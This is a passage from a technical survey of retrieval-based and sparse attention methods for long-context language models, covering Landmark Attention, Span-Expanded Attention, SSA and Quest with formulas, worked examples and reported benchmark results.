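Two follow-up papers in 2023 addressed the problem of untrained and outdated keys. In *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduce LongMem, which freezes the model that writes the store and trains a smaller network alongside it to read from the store. Because the frozen model never changes, its keys can't become outdated. LongMem retrieves chunks of four tokens by the average of their keys, and keeps a learned gate for each head. Even with these chunks, searching a store of 65,536 tokens took 55% as long as running the frozen model.

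In *Focused Transformer*, which shares an author with *Memorizing Transformers*, Tworkowski, Staniszewski and colleagues (2023) gave a model the previous segment of its current document together with segments from unrelated documents. With $d$ segments in total, a normally trained model put only about $1/d$ of its attention mass on the segment from its own document, as if it could not tell the segments apart. The researchers call this the distraction issue. Ordinary training never mixes documents this way, so it doesn't teach the model to give different documents different keys.

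Their remedy is to include the unrelated segments in training and let gradients flow into all the keys. They also drop the gate, so local and retrieved tokens compete directly for attention. They used this method to fine-tune a three-billion-parameter model on 8K-token contexts, and the model found a hidden number in 94.5% of prompts at 100K tokens and 73% at 256K. Three of its layers could attend to the whole past. In these models Tworkowski and colleagues replaced the kNN search with full attention over the store, which was simpler and performed about the same, so the result supports their way of training keys more than it tests the search.

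Later papers still use the original lookup. *Extended Mind Transformers* (2024) applies it to documents that a model has processed in advance. *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) also keeps a store without gradients and selects from it by dot product, but it forms its queries from averages over the previous segment. Finding the best keys is still slow in long texts, and *AttentionIndex* (2026) speeds up this step with a search index.

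### A landmark for each chunk

Landmark Attention makes the search cheaper by scoring chunks instead of tokens. Mohtashami and Jaggi insert a special landmark token after every 50 ordinary tokens. It passes through the layers like any other token, and its key serves as the chunk summary. To train that key, they replace the softmax with a grouped softmax, which normalises scores separately within each group of tokens. If token $j$ has score $s_j$ and belongs to group $G_j$, then

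$$\sigma_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{m:\,G_m = G_j} e^{s_m}}$$

The groups depend on which token is currently attending. One group holds the tokens of its own chunk, up to and including itself, and the landmarks of all earlier chunks. The ordinary tokens of each earlier chunk form a group of their own. The final attention weights are

$$a_j = \begin{cases} \sigma_j & \text{if } j \text{ is in the current chunk} \\ \sigma_j \, \sigma_{L(j)} & \text{if } j \text{ is in an earlier chunk} \\ 0 & \text{if } j \text{ is a landmark} \end{cases}$$

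where $L(j)$ is the landmark of the chunk that contains $j$. A landmark therefore wins a share of attention for its chunk, and the tokens in the chunk divide that share among themselves. All the weights still add up to one. Because landmarks compete with nearby tokens, the model can open an old chunk only by taking attention away from the current one.

As an example, suppose a text is split into chunks of two tokens each. The first chunk is "violin 60318", the second is "rain fell", and the model is now at "answer", the first token of the third. The token "60318" scores 2 and all the other ordinary tokens score 0, while the first landmark scores 3 and the second scores 0. In the current group, which contains the two landmarks and "answer", the first landmark gets $e^3/(e^3+1+1) = 0.909$, and the other two get 0.045 each. Inside the first chunk, "60318" gets $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$ of the landmark's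 weight, so its final weight is $0.909 \times 0.881 = 0.801$.

| Token | Chunk | Weight with all chunks | Weight if only the best old chunk is read |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 1 | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| 60318 | 1 | 0.801 | 0.839 |
| rain | 2 | 0.023 | 0 |
| fell | 2 | 0.023 | 0 |
| answer | 3 | 0.045 | 0.047 |

If the first landmark scored −3 instead of 3, the weight of "60318" would drop to about 0.02, even though its own score stayed the same. If the score of "rain" were raised to 10, its weight could be no more than 0.045, because the second landmark limits the total weight of its chunk. An ordinary softmax would give "rain" nearly all the attention at that score.

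### Reading a long text

After training, the model reads a long text in segments of about 250 tokens and keeps the earlier chunks in a store. Every layer has a store, unlike in Memorizing Transformers. Each head compares the current query with the stored landmarks, selects the $k$ chunks with the highest scores, and applies the grouped softmax to those chunks and the current segment.

The selected chunks still need positions within the range used in training, which was only 512 tokens long. Mohtashami and Jaggi reserve room for $k+1$ chunks in front of the current segment. With $k = 4$ and 51 tokens per chunk, including the landmark, these chunks take 255 positions. A segment of 250 tokens with its five landmarks takes another 255, so the total of 510 fits within the 512.

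During the search, the four most recent chunks keep their true distances, and all older chunks share the position of the first reserved place. After the head selects chunks, the older ones go on the left side of the reserved space, in their original order, and the recent ones go on the right. The store holds keys without RoPE, so the model can apply the rotation for whatever position each key receives.

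This works at any length, but when the model searches for an older chunk, it can't take into account whether the chunk is 1,000 or 30,000 tokens back. Recent chunks need distinct positions because the first token of a segment usually needs the text just before it, and has so little content to search with that it must find that text by position.

Mohtashami and Jaggi also trained 12-layer models from scratch on 512-token texts. With four retrieved chunks, perplexity on books was 14.92 when evaluated on 2,048 tokens and 14.72 on 4,096. Full attention over 512 tokens gave 16.12. But Transformer-XL, which caches recent tokens, did slightly better, with 14.72 and 14.55 at the same two lengths. Transformer-XL can't select old chunks, so much of the improvement over the 512-token model probably comes from giving every token enough recent context.

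Letting each token choose its own chunks also moves a lot of data. On books, with 35 chunks in the store and $k = 4$, the tokens of one segment together often selected all 35. When Mohtashami and Jaggi made the tokens of a segment share one selection per head, each layer usually needed fewer than 10 chunks, but perplexity at 2,048 tokens rose from 14.92 to 15.10.

### The original passkey experiment

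To test recall directly, Mohtashami and Jaggi introduced the passkey task. They hid a random number between 1 and 50,000 at a random place in a prompt and stated it twice. They filled the rest of the prompt with a few repeated sentences, such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The prompt ended with a request for the number, and they counted the first integer in the model's next 100 tokens as the answer.

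Landmark Attention reports results from 50 prompts at each length on LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta with a training length of 2,048 tokens. The original model found the number up to slightly beyond that length and then failed completely. A version fine-tuned with landmarks for 15,000 steps, on texts of only 512 tokens, kept finding it with high accuracy. At the longest length tested, 32,070 tokens, it succeeded in 49 of the 50 prompts (98%).

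At that length, this model's keys and values take about 16 GiB at two bytes per number, too much to fit comfortably on the graphics card. The landmarks alone take about 0.3 GiB. Mohtashami and Jaggi kept the landmarks on the card and the other tokens in ordinary computer memory, and loaded only the selected chunks. To limit how much data had to be moved, each head chose one set of five chunks for a whole segment.

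The experiment shows that a landmark trained on short texts can pick out one chunk among more than 600. The search is easy, though, because only one chunk contains a number and all the others contain the same few sentences. The prompt has no competing passkeys like those that did so much harm in Liu's experiments. With only 50 prompts, the true success rate could be as low as about 89%.

Other researchers still use the task, often with stricter rules. Wang and colleagues tested their models without position encoding at ten fixed depths, with ten numbers per depth. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) counts an answer only if the model gives the number immediately.

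### Tokens and chunks, gates and scores

Both methods choose old tokens by comparing queries with keys, but Memorizing Transformers selects individual tokens, while Landmark Attention selects chunks. Memorizing Transformers can gather 32 tokens from 32 different places, but it has to search every stored key. With 65,536 tokens in the store, Landmark Attention searches about 1,300 landmarks and then reads four chunks of 50 tokens. A chunk also includes the words around a match, which helps when an answer spans several tokens. A single query can't reach all the evidence when it is scattered over more than $k$ places, and neither paper tested that case.

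The methods also use the scores differently. In Memorizing Transformers, a token's score determines whether the head retrieves it and how it ranks against the other retrieved tokens, but the fixed gate sets how much the store contributes overall. In Landmark Attention, the landmark's score determines both whether the chunk is selected and how much attention it gets compared with local text, so a useless chunk can receive almost no weight even if it ranks first.

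This second use of the score, in the grouped softmax, also makes the landmarks trainable. Top-k selection alone gives no gradient, because a tiny change in a score usually leaves the selection unchanged. In the grouped softmax, the same change slightly alters the output, so ordinary next-token training can adjust a landmark to score higher when its chunk is useful. Memorizing Transformers trains its queries, gate and the rest of the model, but no gradient from later lookups reaches the stored keys.

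However, Landmark Attention was sparse only at inference. In training, it used dense attention over 512 tokens, so each token attended to all the earlier chunks in its window, at most about ten. Every landmark therefore received a gradient, including those that a top-k cut would have excluded. But the model was never trained with hundreds of competing landmarks or with most of the chunks missing, and training saved no computation over full attention at the same length. Mohtashami and Jaggi expected the softmaxes in training and inference to behave similarly, and left training with the store to future work. Memorizing Transformers did train with a long store and a real top-k cut, but this meant leaving the stored keys uncorrected.

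Later designs kept the landmark idea but changed how the model learns to use it. *Simplified Sparse Attention via Gist Tokens* (2026) also places a summary token with each chunk, and trains the token under a mask that forces it to encode the chunk's content. One of the resulting models found every passkey in texts of up to 50,000 words, 2.5 times the longest input in that stage of its training. A smaller model did the same in texts of up to 40,000 words, ten times its longest input in that stage. The papers on Grouped Cross-Attention and HiLS-Attention, covered in later sections, re-tested Landmark Attention against methods that train the selection itself.

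## Span-Expanded Attention: reserving part of the context for retrieved tokens

*Expansion Span* (Nunez, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) presents Span-Expanded Attention (SE-Attn), a method from Amazon Web Services that reserves part of each attention layer's context for old tokens chosen by relevance. This part is called the expansion span, and the rest holds recent text as usual. Unlike Landmark Attention, SE-Attn doesn't need extra tokens in the text or a modified softmax.

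The paper uses Span-Expanded Attention mainly to fine-tune existing models on longer texts. In most of its experiments, the model retrieves only during fine-tuning and uses full attention during testing. Those experiments show whether retrieval makes fine-tuning more efficient, but not how well a model can recall old text through the expansion span. A few results in the appendices address recall, and they are less encouraging.

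### Why hybrid models

Nunez and colleagues designed SE-Attn for hybrid models, which combine attention layers with state space layers, though it can also work in an ordinary transformer. A state space layer's fixed-size state loses information about early tokens as new ones arrive. The attention layers can recall exact tokens, but in many hybrids only the most recent ones. The expansion span gives them access to exact tokens from earlier text that the state has begun to lose.

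Other experiments support this view of what each kind of layer does. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention in three hybrids (two sizes of RecurrentGemma and Jamba-Mini-1.6), and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. With only 15% of the attention heads active, retrieval was still nearly perfect. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), researchers kept the 20 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B that mattered most for retrieval and converted the other 492 into state space heads. When they then disabled heads individually, only 5 of the 492 converted heads had a similar effect on retrieval.

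*Overcoming Long Context Limitations of State Space Models* proves that state space models cannot solve a task called multi-query joint recall in less than quadratic time. Adding sparse attention that chooses tokens by their content lets them do so.

Some of the same researchers had earlier built *B’MOJO*, a hybrid that also keeps exact old tokens, but chooses those that were hard to predict rather than those that match the current query. Four of the six have since worked on the fading memory itself, with Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Their *Gated KalmaNet* layer still uses constant memory but solves a regression problem over the whole past as it processes the input.

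### Segments and memory blocks

SE-Attn processes a text of $L$ tokens in segments of $M$ tokens, and each segment can retrieve memory blocks of $S$ tokens from earlier in the text. Nunez and colleagues call the segments "chunks", but the chunks in earlier sections of this report correspond to the memory blocks. With $M = 2{,}048$ and $S = 32$, a text of 8,192 tokens has four segments and 256 memory blocks.

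The layer computes queries, keys and values for all tokens and applies RoPE as usual. It then runs a small attention step inside each memory block, in which every token attends to all $S$ tokens of the block, including later ones. The block's summary $c_j$ is the mean of the $S$ outputs:

$$A_j = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_j K_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_j, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} (A_j)_t$$

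To score block $j$ for segment $i$, the layer takes the dot product of the summary with each of the segment's $M$ queries and adds up the results:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_{t=1}^{M} q_{i,t} \cdot c_j$$

A causal mask sets the score to minus infinity for every block that does not come before the segment. The layer then applies a softmax, which doesn't change the order of the scores, and selects the $k$ blocks with the highest ones. It puts their keys and values in front of the segment's own:

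$$\tilde{K}_i = [K_{b_1}, \dots, K_{b_k}, K_i], \qquad \tilde{V}_i = [V_{b_1}, \dots, V_{b_k}, V_i]$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the selected blocks. Finally, each token in the segment computes ordinary attention over the retrieved tokens and the segment's tokens up to and including itself. A single softmax covers all of these tokens, so a token can give a useless block almost no weight. Memorizing Transformers could not do this because its gate was fixed.

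Nunez and colleagues set $k = 8$ and $S = 32$, which gives 256 retrieved tokens. The last token of a 2,048-token segment attends to 2,304 tokens, of which 11% are retrieved. With segments of 4,096 tokens, it attends to 4,352, of which 6% are retrieved. The first token of a segment attends only to itself and the 256 retrieved tokens. It can't attend to the previous word unless the retrieved tokens include the block just before the segment. In a hybrid, the state space layers still carry information about that word across the boundary.

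The summary $c_j$ is an average of values, but ordinary attention compares queries with keys, so a pre-trained model has never been trained to match its queries to such a summary. Fine-tuning doesn't train this directly either. The scores $R_{ij}$ decide which blocks enter the context, but the final attention doesn't use them, so they receive no gradient from the prediction error, as with any plain top-k selection. Fine-tuning changes the selection only indirectly, by changing the queries and values.

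Retrieved keys in SE-Attn also keep the rotation for their original positions, so a block from 50,000 tokens back has the rotation angles for that distance, even if the model was never trained on them. Landmark Attention instead moved retrieved chunks to nearby positions that were covered in training.

For a text of 65,536 tokens, full attention makes about 2.1 billion comparisons per head, while SE-Attn with segments of 4,096 tokens makes about 215 million. Of these, 134 million are between tokens in the same segment and 63 million are for scoring the blocks. The number of scoring comparisons still grows with the square of the length, as $L^2/S$. But because $R_{ij}$ is a plain sum, a program can add up each segment's queries first and get the same scores from about 15,000 dot products. In timings by Nunez and colleagues, SE-Attn was faster than full attention on long texts and took about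 as long as a sliding window. Like other methods that select old tokens afresh, it does not shrink the KV cache.

### One selection for thousands of tokens

The score $R_{ij}$ has an index for the segment and one for the block, but none for the individual token. Every token in a segment therefore gets the same eight blocks. Taking the summary out of the sum shows what the selection depends on:

$$R_{ij} = \left(\sum_{t=1}^{M} q_{i,t}\right) \cdot c_j$$

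Only the sum of the segment's queries matters, and it includes the queries of tokens late in the segment. Suppose a segment has four tokens and the layer retrieves only one of two earlier blocks.

| Token in the segment | Match with block 1 | Match with block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 |

Block 2 has the highest score, so the first token reads block 2 although its own query matches only block 1. If the fourth token's match with block 2 were 1 instead of 3, all four tokens would read block 1. The last token of the segment therefore affects which block the first one reads.

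This breaks the usual rule that a token may depend only on the text before it. During training, a model predicts the second token from the first, but in SE-Attn the choice of blocks already gives information about the second token and all those after it. For instance, if a character's name is about to appear, the blocks that mention this character may already score higher.

Nunez and colleagues don't address this. Their mask excludes later memory blocks, and they point out that retrieved tokens cannot attend to the segment's tokens, but neither safeguard changes the sum over the queries. The shifted sparse attention they use for comparison has a similar flaw. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2023) introduced shifted sparse attention in *LongLoRA*, where they mention the possible leak and say that a small change to the mask prevents it.

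The leak in SE-Attn is probably small. For the fourth segment of an 8,192-token text, SE-Attn selects 8 of 192 blocks, which can leak at most about 45 bits of information. That is about 0.02 bits for each of the segment's 2,048 tokens, which could lower perplexity by at most about 1.5% per selection. Several layers make their own selections, so the limit for a whole model is higher, but the model would also have to learn to decode the leaked information.

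When the model generates text, the later tokens of the segment don't exist yet, so it has to select blocks using only the queries so far. Early in a segment, that selection can differ a lot from the one the full segment would produce, and the model was trained with selections based on full segments.

### What HyLoRA trains

Nunez and colleagues start from pre-trained models and change only a small part of the weights. They build on LoRA, a common method that freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank-32 correction, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

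Plain LoRA works poorly for extending a model to longer texts. When Chen and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B to 32,768 tokens with their shifted attention, perplexity on books was 11.44 with LoRA and 8.08 when they trained all the weights. Raising the rank to 256 did not help. Also training the embedding and normalisation layers, which are a small part of the model, lowered perplexity to 8.12. Nunez and colleagues call this version LoRA+.

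HyLoRA adapts LoRA+ to hybrid models by also training the short convolutions commonly included in state space layers, which mix each token's vector with those of its neighbours. These convolutions make up about 0.7% of the parameters in Mamba-2-Hybrid, the main model in the experiments. The other weights of the state space layers stay frozen.

HyLoRA did clearly better than LoRA and LoRA+ on RULER's long-context tasks, whether the model used SE-Attn or full attention in fine-tuning. Perplexity did not reflect this difference in recall. At 8,192 tokens it was 10.29 with LoRA, 10.49 with LoRA+ and 10.45 with HyLoRA, and LoRA also had the lowest perplexity at 65,536 tokens. Raising HyLoRA's rank from 8 to 64 also improved the RULER scores, while perplexity at 65,536 tokens got slightly worse, from 13.84 to 14.28.

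### Fine-tuning with retrieval, testing with full attention

Mamba-2-Hybrid has 2.7 billion parameters and was pre-trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. Nunez and colleagues fine-tuned it on texts of 8,192 tokens for 1,000 steps, or about half a billion tokens, on one machine with eight graphics cards. They compared SE-Attn with full attention, a sliding window of 4,096 tokens and shifted sparse attention.

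Shifted sparse attention divides the text into groups, each a quarter of its length, and computes attention only within each group. In half of the heads, the groups start half a group later, so information can pass from one group to the next. Chen and colleagues meant it only for fine-tuning, and had their models use full attention afterwards. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B this way worked almost as well as fine-tuning it with full attention. At 8,192 tokens, perplexity was 8.04 with shifted attention and 8.02 with full attention.

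Nunez and colleagues follow the same practice. They argue that efficiency matters less after training because the compute needed to generate each token grows only linearly with context length. But processing the prompt still takes compute that grows quadratically with its length, and the model has to keep the whole cache.

The table shows the main results for Mamba-2-Hybrid. All the models use full attention in these tests. Perplexity is measured on books, Qasper contains questions about research papers, and NarrativeQA contains questions about long stories.

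| Attention in fine-tuning | Perplexity at 8,192 | Perplexity at 32,768 | Qasper | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 14.99 | 26.37 | 15.2 | 3.7 |
| Full attention | 10.28 | 11.14 | 27.0 | 19.8 |
| Sliding window | 10.80 | 13.45 | 24.9 | 15.4 |
| Shifted sparse attention | 12.89 | 16.37 | 17.4 | 8.5 |
| SE-Attn | 10.45 | 12.64 | 26.7 | 18.0 |

SE-Attn came closest to full attention on all four measures. On a third long-context task, SWDE, fine-tuning made almost no difference, and every model scored between 84.6 and 86.4. Scores on short tasks hardly changed either.

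Shifted attention did much worse on the hybrid than it had on Llama 2. Nunez and colleagues trained it at a tenth of the learning rate they used for the other methods, but they also tried the higher rate and found no improvement.

The RULER score here is an average over eleven tasks: eight needle tests, variable tracking and two aggregation tasks. The model fine-tuned with SE-Attn came close to the one fine-tuned with full attention and did better than the other two, including on texts longer than 8,192 tokens. Its biggest gains were on the needle tests and variable tracking.

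The researchers fine-tuned two control models to test whether the choice of blocks matters. One processed each segment on its own, with no retrieval, and did much worse on RULER. The other retrieved blocks at random and scored between that model and the one that chose blocks by relevance. Attending to distant text during fine-tuning therefore helps, and choosing relevant text helps more. But these tests also used full attention, so they don't show whether the selection would find a needle when the model has to depend on it.

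Several other choices affected the RULER scores. Switching at random between segments of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens worked better than either fixed length, perhaps because the model can't adapt to fixed boundaries. For the same number of retrieved tokens, a few large blocks tended to work better than many small ones, even though small blocks allow a more precise selection. Nunez and colleagues suggest that more candidates make the search harder, and that LoRA may not give the model enough capacity to learn it. Another reason could be that the scores used to select blocks receive no gradient.

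They also tried summarising each block with a non-trainable landmark token, but this did worse than using the mean of the attention outputs. The result does not test Landmark Attention, which depends on training the landmarks.

The results also depended on the fine-tuning data. Variable tracking improved more when 30% of the data was C++ code than when it was all ordinary text. Fine-tuning only on books lowered the SE-Attn model's perplexity on books at 32,768 tokens from 12.64 to 12.28, but it also lowered the model's RULER scores and its average on the three long-context tasks, which fell from 43.6 to 41.6.

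SE-Attn also helped a model without state space layers. Nunez and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 1 7B on texts of 16,384 tokens, eight times its pre-training length. At that length, perplexity was 8.01 with SE-Attn, 8.35 with a sliding window and 8.58 with shifted attention. On RULER, SE-Attn did about 5% better than the other two. The researchers also applied SE-Attn to Zamba2, another hybrid.

### Running the model with its own retrieval

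In an appendix, Nunez and colleagues test each model with the attention used to fine-tune it. One test, the easiest needle test in RULER, hides a single number among a few repeated sentences. The SE-Attn model did worse with its own retrieval than with full attention, and the sliding-window model also did worse with its window. Nunez and colleagues therefore recommend full attention at inference.

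One likely cause is the shared selection. If a 20-token question comes at the end of a 4,096-token segment, it contributes only about 0.5% of the queries in the sum. Nearly all the others come from the filler, so the selected blocks may have little to do with the question. Mohtashami and Jaggi also shared one selection in their passkey test, but their segments were only about 250 tokens long, and they had trained their landmarks. Nunez and colleagues did not test how much the sharing matters.

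Perplexity gives a very different picture. In the next table, each fine-tuned model uses the same attention in the test as in fine-tuning.

| Attention in fine-tuning and testing | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 10.28 | 10.39 | 11.14 | 12.38 |
| SE-Attn | 10.47 | 10.70 | 10.91 | 10.96 |
| Sliding window | 10.33 | 10.22 | 10.16 | 10.16 |
| Shifted sparse attention | 10.73 | 10.76 | 11.85 | 13.72 |

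At 65,536 tokens, SE-Attn has clearly lower perplexity than full attention, and the sliding window has the lowest. The sliding window's attention layers can access only the most recent 4,096 tokens, so, as in the StreamingLLM experiments, its low perplexity is not evidence that the model retains information from the beginning of the book.

SE-Attn's advantage over full attention is not good evidence of recall either. At 65,536 tokens, the text is eight times the fine-tuning length, so full attention covers tens of thousands of keys at distances longer than any in fine-tuning. SE-Attn attends to at most 256 of them. It may do better just because it uses so few of these keys, even if the blocks it retrieves contain nothing useful.

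The sliding window may outperform SE-Attn because it lets tokens attend to more recent text, so its advantage doesn't prove that retrieved tokens do harm. With a sliding window, almost every token can attend to the 4,095 tokens before it, while a token in a 4,096-token segment can attend to only about 2,048 earlier tokens in its segment on average. A fair test would add the same retrieved blocks to a sliding window.

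The clearest evidence comes from running each model with both its own attention method and full attention, using the same weights. At 32,768 tokens, the SE-Attn model had a perplexity of 10.91 with its own retrieval and 12.64 with full attention. The sliding-window model had a perplexity of 10.16 with its sliding window and 13.45 with full attention. Full attention made both models worse at average prediction at this length, but better on the needle test.

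Shen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, provide a formula that helps explain this. Suppose a selector leaves out tokens that would have received a share $\delta$ of the attention mass. The resulting change in the attention output is then limited by

$$\|h_{\text{full}} - h_{\text{sparse}}\| \le \delta \left( \max_{j\ \text{dropped}} \|v_j\| + \|h_{\text{sparse}}\| \right)$$

For most words in a book, recent tokens receive most of the attention mass, so $\delta$ is small and leaving out old text changes little. When the model answers a question about a needle, some heads need to put most of their attention on a few old tokens. If the selector misses those tokens, $\delta$ is close to 1 for these heads, and the output can be completely different.

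Shen and colleagues also measured directly how the attention used in training interacts with the attention used in testing. They trained models with the architecture of Llama-3.2-1B from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion with texts of 32K tokens. The sparse models use MoBA's selection, which picks 16 blocks of 16 tokens for each query. This also gives 256 tokens, but without thousands of local tokens in addition. The table shows the percentage of needles found.

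| Attention in training | Attention in testing | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 93.2 |
| Full | Sparse | 53 | 11.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Sparse | Sparse | 82 | 27.6 | 12.4 | 3 |
| Sparse | Full | 99 | 73.2 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Both (SSA) | Sparse | 89.2 | 34.8 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Both (SSA) | Full | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 70.6 |

Training a model with the sparse attention it will later use raises accuracy at 4K tokens from 53% to 82%. But all the sparse runs miss most needles at 8K tokens and beyond, even though every query makes its own selection. SE-Attn's poor needle results may therefore have causes besides the shared selection. Reading only 256 old tokens, chosen by comparing queries with averages, seems unreliable in itself.

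The fourth row shows that training with sparse attention and testing with full attention can also fail. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the tokens that the selection leaves out. These tokens never enter the softmax, so the model gets little training in keeping their weights low, and they distract it when full attention brings them back. The SE-Attn models had less of this problem. They had learned full attention in pre-training, and their fine-tuning was short and still used ordinary attention within segments of thousands of tokens.

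The SSA models use full attention in half of the training steps and sparse attention in the other half. Training also pushes the two kinds of attention towards producing the same output at each layer, which adds about 17% overhead on 8K-token texts. With sparse attention, the SSA models had the best results at 4K and 8K tokens, but MoBA did better at 16K. With full attention, they remained usable up to 16K, but their performance dropped at 32K.

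Sparse attention can also match full attention's predictions on average when a model uses it throughout training. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the training loss of a model with built-in selection stayed almost identical to that of a full-attention model over three trillion tokens. But training loss, like perplexity, can stay low even when recall gets worse.

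## Quest and other selection methods applied to models without retraining

Landmark Attention and SE-Attn both train a model before it retrieves past tokens. Other methods add selection to a model already trained with full attention, without changing its weights. This can reduce accuracy because the model reads only a few tokens and because a fast selector may pick the wrong ones.

In exact top-k decoding, the model scores all past keys exactly for each new token and attends only to the $k$ highest. This saves little time, but it isolates the loss from attending to only $k$ tokens by showing what a selector that ranked every token correctly could achieve.

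### Reading only the highest-scoring tokens

In *Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention*, Xiu, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran exact top-k decoding on two open models. They tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, extended to long contexts, on the 128K-token version of HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, and Qwen3-32B on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents. In both cases top-k decoding matched or beat full attention, even when it kept only a small share of the tokens. They report similar results for mathematics problems. They don't isolate why attending to fewer tokens would improve results, but reduced dilution of attention is a plausible reason.

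*Kascade* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 2WikiMultihopQA questions as well as it did with full attention when every layer but the first attended to only the top 2.5% of tokens. In *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025), models kept over 95% of their performance on RULER and two collections of shorter tasks while attending to less than 2% of the input.

These results somewhat overstate how well selection works. The model reads the prompt, which usually includes the question, with full attention and switches to top-k attention only when it starts generating. The last token of the prompt can therefore already gather the answer from anywhere in the text. If the answer is one word, there may be little left to retrieve.

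A real selector also makes mistakes. Xiu and colleagues tested how much these matter by giving each head of the Llama model 2,048 tokens and varying how many of them belonged to the true top 2,048. Scores on HELMET rose with that proportion and then levelled off, so a selector doesn't have to be perfect. (The trained selector in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, covered in a later section, averages about 60% on this measure.) They also fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint of the model with top-k attention at 1% of the tokens. The fine-tuned model did better under top-k decoding than the original, and its attention was more concentrated.

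### How Quest finds the right pages

*Quest* (Tang, Zhao et al., 2024) introduced one of the best-known fast selectors. It is based on the observation that a token's importance depends on the query. In the prompt "A is B. C is D. A is", the token "B" gets hardly any attention until the final "is", when it becomes the answer, so a method that had already deleted "B" for lack of attention would fail.

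Quest therefore keeps the whole KV cache and divides it into pages, which are chunks of 16 tokens. For each page it stores two vectors: the smallest value that any key in the page has in each dimension, $m$, and the largest, $M$. When a query $q$ arrives, Quest gives the page the score

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \max(q_i m_i,\; q_i M_i)$$

The $i$-th coordinate $k_i$ of every key in the page lies between $m_i$ and $M_i$, so $q_i k_i$ can't exceed the larger of $q_i m_i$ and $q_i M_i$. The sum $U$ of these larger products over all coordinates is therefore an upper bound on the dot product of $q$ with any key in the page. Quest selects the pages with the highest bounds and runs ordinary attention over their tokens.

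Here is an invented example with two dimensions, two keys per page and the query $q = (2, -1)$.

| Page | Keys | Their scores | Score of the average key | $m$ | $M$ | Quest's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0), (−3, 1) | 6, −7 | −0.5 | (−3, 0) | (3, 1) | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| B | (1, −1), (1, 0) | 3, 2 | 2.5 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| C | (4, 4), (0, −3) | 4, 3 | 3.5 | (0, −3) | (4, 4) | 8 + 3 = 11 |

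The key with the highest score, 6, is in page A. A selector that ranks pages by their average key, as MoBA does, puts A last because the other key in the page cancels out the best one. With a budget of two pages, it would read C and B, while Quest reads C and A and so finds the best key.

But Quest ranks C first, although no key in C scores above 4. Its bound of 11 is the score a key at (4, −3) would have, but C contains no such key. The 4 comes from one key and the −3 from the other. With a budget of one page, Quest would miss the best key too. In a real model, with 128 dimensions and 16 keys per page, the bound combines coordinates from many keys, so it can be far too high.

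The two vectors stored for each 16-token page take as much memory as one token's key and value, so Quest makes the cache a sixteenth larger. For each query, it loads these vectors and the selected pages. With a 64K-token text and a budget of 4K tokens, this is equivalent to loading an eighth of the original cache. With 32K tokens and a budget of 2,048, attention ran about seven times faster. Generation as a whole ran 1.7 times faster, or 2.2 times with weights compressed to four bits.

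Tang and colleagues keep full attention in the first two layers. In a seven-billion-parameter model, they found that they could drop over 90% of tokens in most layers but less than 10% in the first two.

In the Quest paper's passkey test, the model read the filler with full attention and then processed the question token by token under selection, which is stricter than top-k decoding. On prompts of 10K tokens, LongChat-7B found the passkey in 65% of trials with a budget of 32 tokens and in 99% with 64. On prompts of 100K tokens, a Llama 2 model extended with YaRN found it in 88% of trials with a budget of 256 tokens and in all trials with 2,048. StreamingLLM and two eviction methods stayed at or below 10% at both lengths because they had usually discarded the passkey before the question.

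This is far better than the 3.6% that Shen and colleagues measured at 32K tokens when a full-attention model used MoBA's method to select 256 tokens. The bound probably helps, but the two full-attention layers, the larger models and the repetitive filler in the passkey test may help too.

Quest misses many of the highest-scoring tokens on harder material. *OpenAttention* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the top 32 tokens several selectors find. Quest found 77% when limited to a sixteenth of the text and 66% when limited to a thirty-second. SparQ and Double Sparsity, which estimate a score for every token from a few dimensions of its key, found between 94% and 97%.

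### Budgets that follow the attention mass

A fixed $k$ treats all heads alike, although their attention differs enormously. Lin, Tang and colleagues, in *Twilight* (2025), propose to fix the attention mass instead. Top-p selection takes the smallest set of tokens whose weights $a_i$ add up to at least $p$:

$$I = \arg\min_{I} |I| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in I} a_i \ge p$$

The name comes from a common way of choosing a model's next word, which keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to $p$. In attention, the rule limits the error directly, because the dropped share $\delta$ in the bound from Shen and colleagues can't exceed $1-p$.

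In one head that Lin and colleagues plot, the top 16 tokens hold 67% of the attention mass, the top 97 hold 80% and the top 1,024 hold 87%. A fixed budget of 1,024 therefore reads over ten times as many tokens as a budget of 97 to capture seven percentage points more of the mass, while a budget of 16 misses a third of it. Heads in the same layer also differed: to reach the same threshold, one needed 37 tokens and another 2,707. With $k = 256$, the first would read 219 tokens more than it needs, and the second would read less than a tenth of what it needs. The number also varied between layers (from 27 to 356 in their examples), between queries in one prompt (120 to 185), and between prompts.

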